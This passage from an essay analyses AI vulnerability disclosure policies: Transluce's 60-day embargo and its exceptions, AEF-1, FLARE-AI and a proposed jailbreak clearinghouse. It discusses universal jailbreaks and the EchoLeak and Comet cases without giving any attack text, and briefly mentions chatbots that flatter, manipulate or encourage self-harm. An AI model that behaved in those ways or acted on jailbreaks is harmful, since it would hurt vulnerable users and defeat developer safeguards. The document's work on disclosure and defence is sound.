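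For behavioral flaws such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in mental distress, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make one during the delay, and whether secrecy would protect the public. This distinction is sensible because if a chatbot encourages self-harm, parents can act on the news immediately, while an attacker gains almost nothing from it.

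If Google is right that jailbreaks require long-term work, many universal jailbreaks have no specific fix and so fail the third condition of Transluce's definition. Yet Transluce gives universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability. It would be clearer to replace the condition with a test of whether advance notice would let anyone reduce the harm, for instance by adding a filter.

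A sixty-day limit would have been long enough for Perplexity's first repairs to Comet but too short for Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak. In the EchoLeak case, Transluce would have had to grant an extension or publish while customers were still exposed. A limit that can be extended by agreement suits both cases, provided the developer has to show progress to get an extension.

If Transluce believes a security vulnerability may transfer, it "may also disclose details" to other developers and to platforms hosting the affected systems. In the invented example, it could warn the makers of B and C without first proving that their products were vulnerable, but it does not commit to doing so. A stronger rule would require a warning whenever the finder has a stated reason for suspicion and can send the details safely.

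Transluce also reserves the right to withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially about open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. For Model A, it could report on 15 November that the jailbreak exists and how often it works, but never release the text. The 60-day wait would mainly give the makers of Models B and C time to protect their products. It would do little for people threatened by existing copies of Model A.

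Another exception allows Transluce to skip advance notice to companies that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This protects Transluce's staff and gives companies a reason to improve their terms. It could also apply very widely, since Piao and colleagues' figures imply that only about a fifth of the 264 AI companies they studied had any safe harbour clause. A jailbreak of a retaliating company's product may harm people who had no say in the company's policies. Transluce could protect both these people and its own staff by sending the warning through CERT/CC.

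The remaining exceptions let Transluce remove personal information, withhold some attack text to test repairs, and follow binding agreements it signed in return for privileged access. A developer could therefore use such an agreement to override the 60-day limit. Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy where the agreement permits.

Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum called *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Requirement 5.4, as Transluce describes it, is that evaluators publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities found during independent evaluations. That description includes no deadline, so the 60-day limit appears to be Transluce's own choice, and another evaluator could presumably set a different one.

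SecureBio, which also follows AEF-1, withholds hazardous biological information but does not let developers remove unfavourable results. When it redacts something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Transluce would benefit from adopting this last rule, because readers otherwise can't tell how much they are missing from a redacted finding.

### Objections and replies

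A central collection of working jailbreaks would be a valuable target for attackers. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this danger and designed FLARE-AI so that it does not store reports centrally. This removes one target, but every recipient still gets a copy. If each of 12 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be:

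1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11

FLARE-AI's access controls would give developers the full details of a report but share only the public information with incident databases. That should help prevent leaks, but the team has not published a test of the controls under attack. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would be a more attractive target because it would host shared collections of jailbreaks for training classifiers. CERT/CC's long experience with unpublished software flaws is some evidence that a central body can manage this kind of risk, although a stolen jailbreak may be easier to use than most of those flaws.

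Fear of lawsuits may also keep companies from taking part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite as evidence OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. OpenAI later backed away from the bill. The testimony shows that at least one developer worries about such lawsuits, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report because of them. One reply is that a clearinghouse would keep its own record, so a record would exist even if a company stayed silent. Another is that legal and regulatory pressure could push companies to take part. Both replies are plausible, but no evidence from AI companies supports either yet.

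The best-supported objection is that there may be too many reports to grade. At a CVE Program (2026) forum on 30 July, participants said AI-assisted discovery had increased the work of checking, repairing and numbering software flaws. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's developers that slight variations on the same jailbreak could flood the system. Easier reporting could make this worse, because 50 people who each send the same jailbreak to ten organisations create 500 reports to sort.

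The researchers suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings, so that staff can group them. A clearinghouse could also check each group once for every company, which is a good reason to prefer a central grader to a tool that only forwards reports. There is some evidence that independent grading is workable. At the DEF CON security conference in 2024, hundreds of participants tested a system for reporting AI flaws. They submitted reports with statistical support, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues cite the event as proof that such testing is feasible at scale. But a conference lasts a few days and has volunteers on hand, so the event is weak evidence about a service that must run all year.

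Finally, companies can refuse to take part. FLARE-AI had only a few active recipients at its launch, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede that it depends on developers choosing to engage. They ask each developer to commit to a shared severity standard if its competitors do the same. That could overcome the fear of being the only company to publish embarrassing results, but the commitment would be voluntary.

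The clearinghouse could set a publication deadline without any company's consent. This option has the most evidence behind it, because Google Project Zero reported faster repairs after it introduced fixed deadlines. That evidence comes from ordinary software, however. For jailbreaks, the clearinghouse would have to withhold the attack and publish only the product's name, the success rate and the date of the first notice. Customers and regulators could still use that information to press the company for a repair.
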